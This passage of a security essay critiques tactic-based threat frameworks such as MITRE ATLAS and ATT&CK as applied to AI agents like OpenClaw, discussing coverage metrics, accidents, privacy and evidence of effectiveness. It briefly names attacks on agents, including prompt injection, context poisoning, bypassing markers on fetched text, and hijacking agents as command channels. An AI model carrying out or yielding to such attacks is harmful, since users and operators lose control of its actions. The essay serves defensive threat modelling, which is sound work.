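**Grouping by tactic can lead people to fill every column for its own sake.** A matrix with an empty column looks unfinished, so a team may invent a weak threat or list a weak defence to complete it. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025) maps the layers of its proposed defence to ATLAS's tactics as a preliminary validation, and concludes that the mapping helps confirm that the design deals with those tactics effectively. But a mapping shows only that someone has assigned a defence to each tactic. For example, OpenClaw's markers around fetched text would fill the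 Execution column, although an adaptive attacker can get past them.

An empty column can still prompt a useful question, as OpenClaw's missing Command and Control group does. Leaving a column empty is reasonable if someone writes down why.

**Grouping by tactic assumes a deliberate attacker.** All 16 of ATLAS's tactic definitions begin with "The adversary is". In Van hamme and colleagues' example of a model error, a developer asks OpenClaw to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The model writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid", so it also cancels old bookings that customers have paid for. Those customers receive false cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund them. The error causes serious harm but doesn't fit any tactic, because there is no attacker.

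MITRE built ATLAS to describe attackers, so leaving out accidents is not a flaw. Some defences work against both attacks and accidents. For example, a person who checks database changes could catch a malicious command as well as a mistaken one. But a team that uses a tactic list as its only threat model will probably overlook accidents, so this is the most serious of the objections for agents that act without asking. MATRA covers accidents by treating them as another source of harm.

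Privacy is a similar gap. An agent might link a person's WhatsApp and Telegram accounts during its normal work, without anyone attacking it. *TRACE* describes LINDDUN, a method like STRIDE with categories for privacy, including linking information about a person. Van hamme and colleagues say MATRA does not cover such threats either.

**Grouping by tactic records known behaviour and lags behind new attacks.** MITRE's standards of evidence make some delay unavoidable, especially in ATT&CK. The other methods reduce the delay less than they appear to. An analyst using MATRA still takes techniques from existing catalogues, so an attack missing from all of them may also be missing from the attack tree. STRIDE's six categories are broad enough to include new attacks, but someone has to think of the attack first.

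Papers also rename existing stages more often than they identify new ones. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* adds a stage called Context Manipulation to five tactics from ATT&CK and describes it as having no equivalent in traditional intrusion frameworks. That claim is reasonable for frameworks written for corporate networks, but ATLAS had included AI Agent Context Poisoning as a technique under Persistence since September 2025.

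### Does ATLAS lack lateral movement and command and control?

ATLAS already had tactics for lateral movement and command and control when a March 2026 draft from the Cloud Security Alliance claimed it had neither. MITRE created the current record for Command and Control (AML.TA0014) in April 2024 and the one for Lateral Movement (AML.TA0015) in October 2025. By the end of January 2026, ATLAS also had a technique for using a victim's AI agent as a command and control channel (AML.T0108).

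The draft also proposed six new technique IDs, AML.T0090 to AML.T0095, but MITRE had already assigned all six by early November 2025. AML.T0090, for example, is OS Credential Dumping. Anyone who adopted the proposed IDs would have had two meanings for each. The draft may rely on an old copy of ATLAS, although a copy from autumn 2025 would already have included Command and Control.

Their criticism holds up better for systems where several agents work together. ATLAS has only three techniques under Lateral Movement. None of its newer techniques (AML.T0080 to AML.T0115) deals specifically with moving from one agent to another, taking over the agent that coordinates the rest, or passing malicious instructions down a chain of delegated tasks. An analyst can describe these attacks with general entries such as prompt injection and tool use, but the labels would not show that the attack had spread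 between agents. Huang's analysis of OpenClaw does have separate entries for starting sub-agents and for messages between agents.

### What would "we cover 80% of techniques" mean?

Companies often turn a tactic matrix into a score by counting the techniques they can deal with. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked. They also found at least 19 vendors that mentioned ATT&CK in advertisements.

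A coverage score of 80% means little until the company explains what it counts as coverage. Strom and colleagues ask whether the term means collecting relevant data, raising an alert, preventing the attack or having tested the defence. They also ask how many detection rules a technique needs before it counts as covered. For some techniques, such as the use of stolen accounts, it may be enough to record every login and examine the suspicious ones.

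Virkud and colleagues' figures show how much the definition matters:

| What counts as covered | Share of ATT&CK's 191 techniques |
|---|---|
| Any rule from Carbon Black | 55% |
| Any rule from Splunk | 52% |
| Any rule from Elastic | 48% |
| Only high-risk rules from Splunk | 25% |
| Only high-risk rules from Elastic | 26% |
| Any rule from any of the three | 72% |

A company that claimed 80% would therefore be claiming more than all three products together. That could be true if it had other defences, but it may be using a generous definition.

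The three products had no rule for 53 techniques, often for good reason. For 21 of these, Virkud and colleagues found no effective method of detection. Another eight take place on systems the targeted company doesn't own, such as when an attacker reads its social media. To get a perfect score, a vendor would have to add rules that produced many false alarms, which would make its product less useful.

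The count also includes each covered technique once, however many rules it has. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, while roughly a tenth of techniques in each product had a single rule. Vendors also label the same behaviour differently, so two products can cover the same technique but detect different attacks.

A team's coverage score can change even if its defences stay the same. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025 and 101 in July 2026. A team that covered 53 of them in September would have scored 80%. By July, the same defences would have scored 52%, assuming MITRE had kept all 53 techniques and the defences covered none of the new ones.

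The percentage of ATLAS techniques that a project's threat model covers can be almost meaningless. OpenClaw's 22 threats map to six valid techniques, or 6% of the catalogue, not counting sub-techniques, but one of the six is prompt injection, probably the most important threat to the agent. Adding every obscure technique would raise the percentage without making OpenClaw much safer.

Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist for these reasons. They want anyone who claims coverage to explain which procedures it includes, and they recommend a continuing cycle of studying attackers, building defences and testing them. Virkud and colleagues likewise conclude that coverage is a poor measure of what a product can detect.

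### Do these methods lead to better security?

There is surprisingly little evidence on whether a team with a tactic list finds more threats, or builds better defences, than a similar team without one. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 417 peer-reviewed publications on how people apply ATT&CK, but wide use does not show that the tactic list helps. Experiments that test this for ATT&CK or ATLAS seem to be missing, and Van hamme and colleagues' study of MATRA has no comparison group.

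Researchers have tested older methods more directly. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) notes that Microsoft had published no evidence that the component-by-component version of STRIDE works. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024), teams in a controlled experiment did better with the version that examines interactions. In another experiment, people using attack trees found more threats than people who described how someone might misuse the system, but the difference was not statistically significant.

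Findings that one method works better than another do not always replicate. One experiment found that a visual method of risk assessment was better than a textual one for identifying threats. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) reports that when researchers repeated the comparison, the two methods produced threats and defences of equivalent quality.

The most encouraging evidence is a case study by Stevens and colleagues, described in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, of threat analysis inside a working organisation. Staff still considered the analysis useful after 30 and 120 days. This suggests that threat modelling in general is useful, but the study measured staff opinion and did not identify tactics as the reason.
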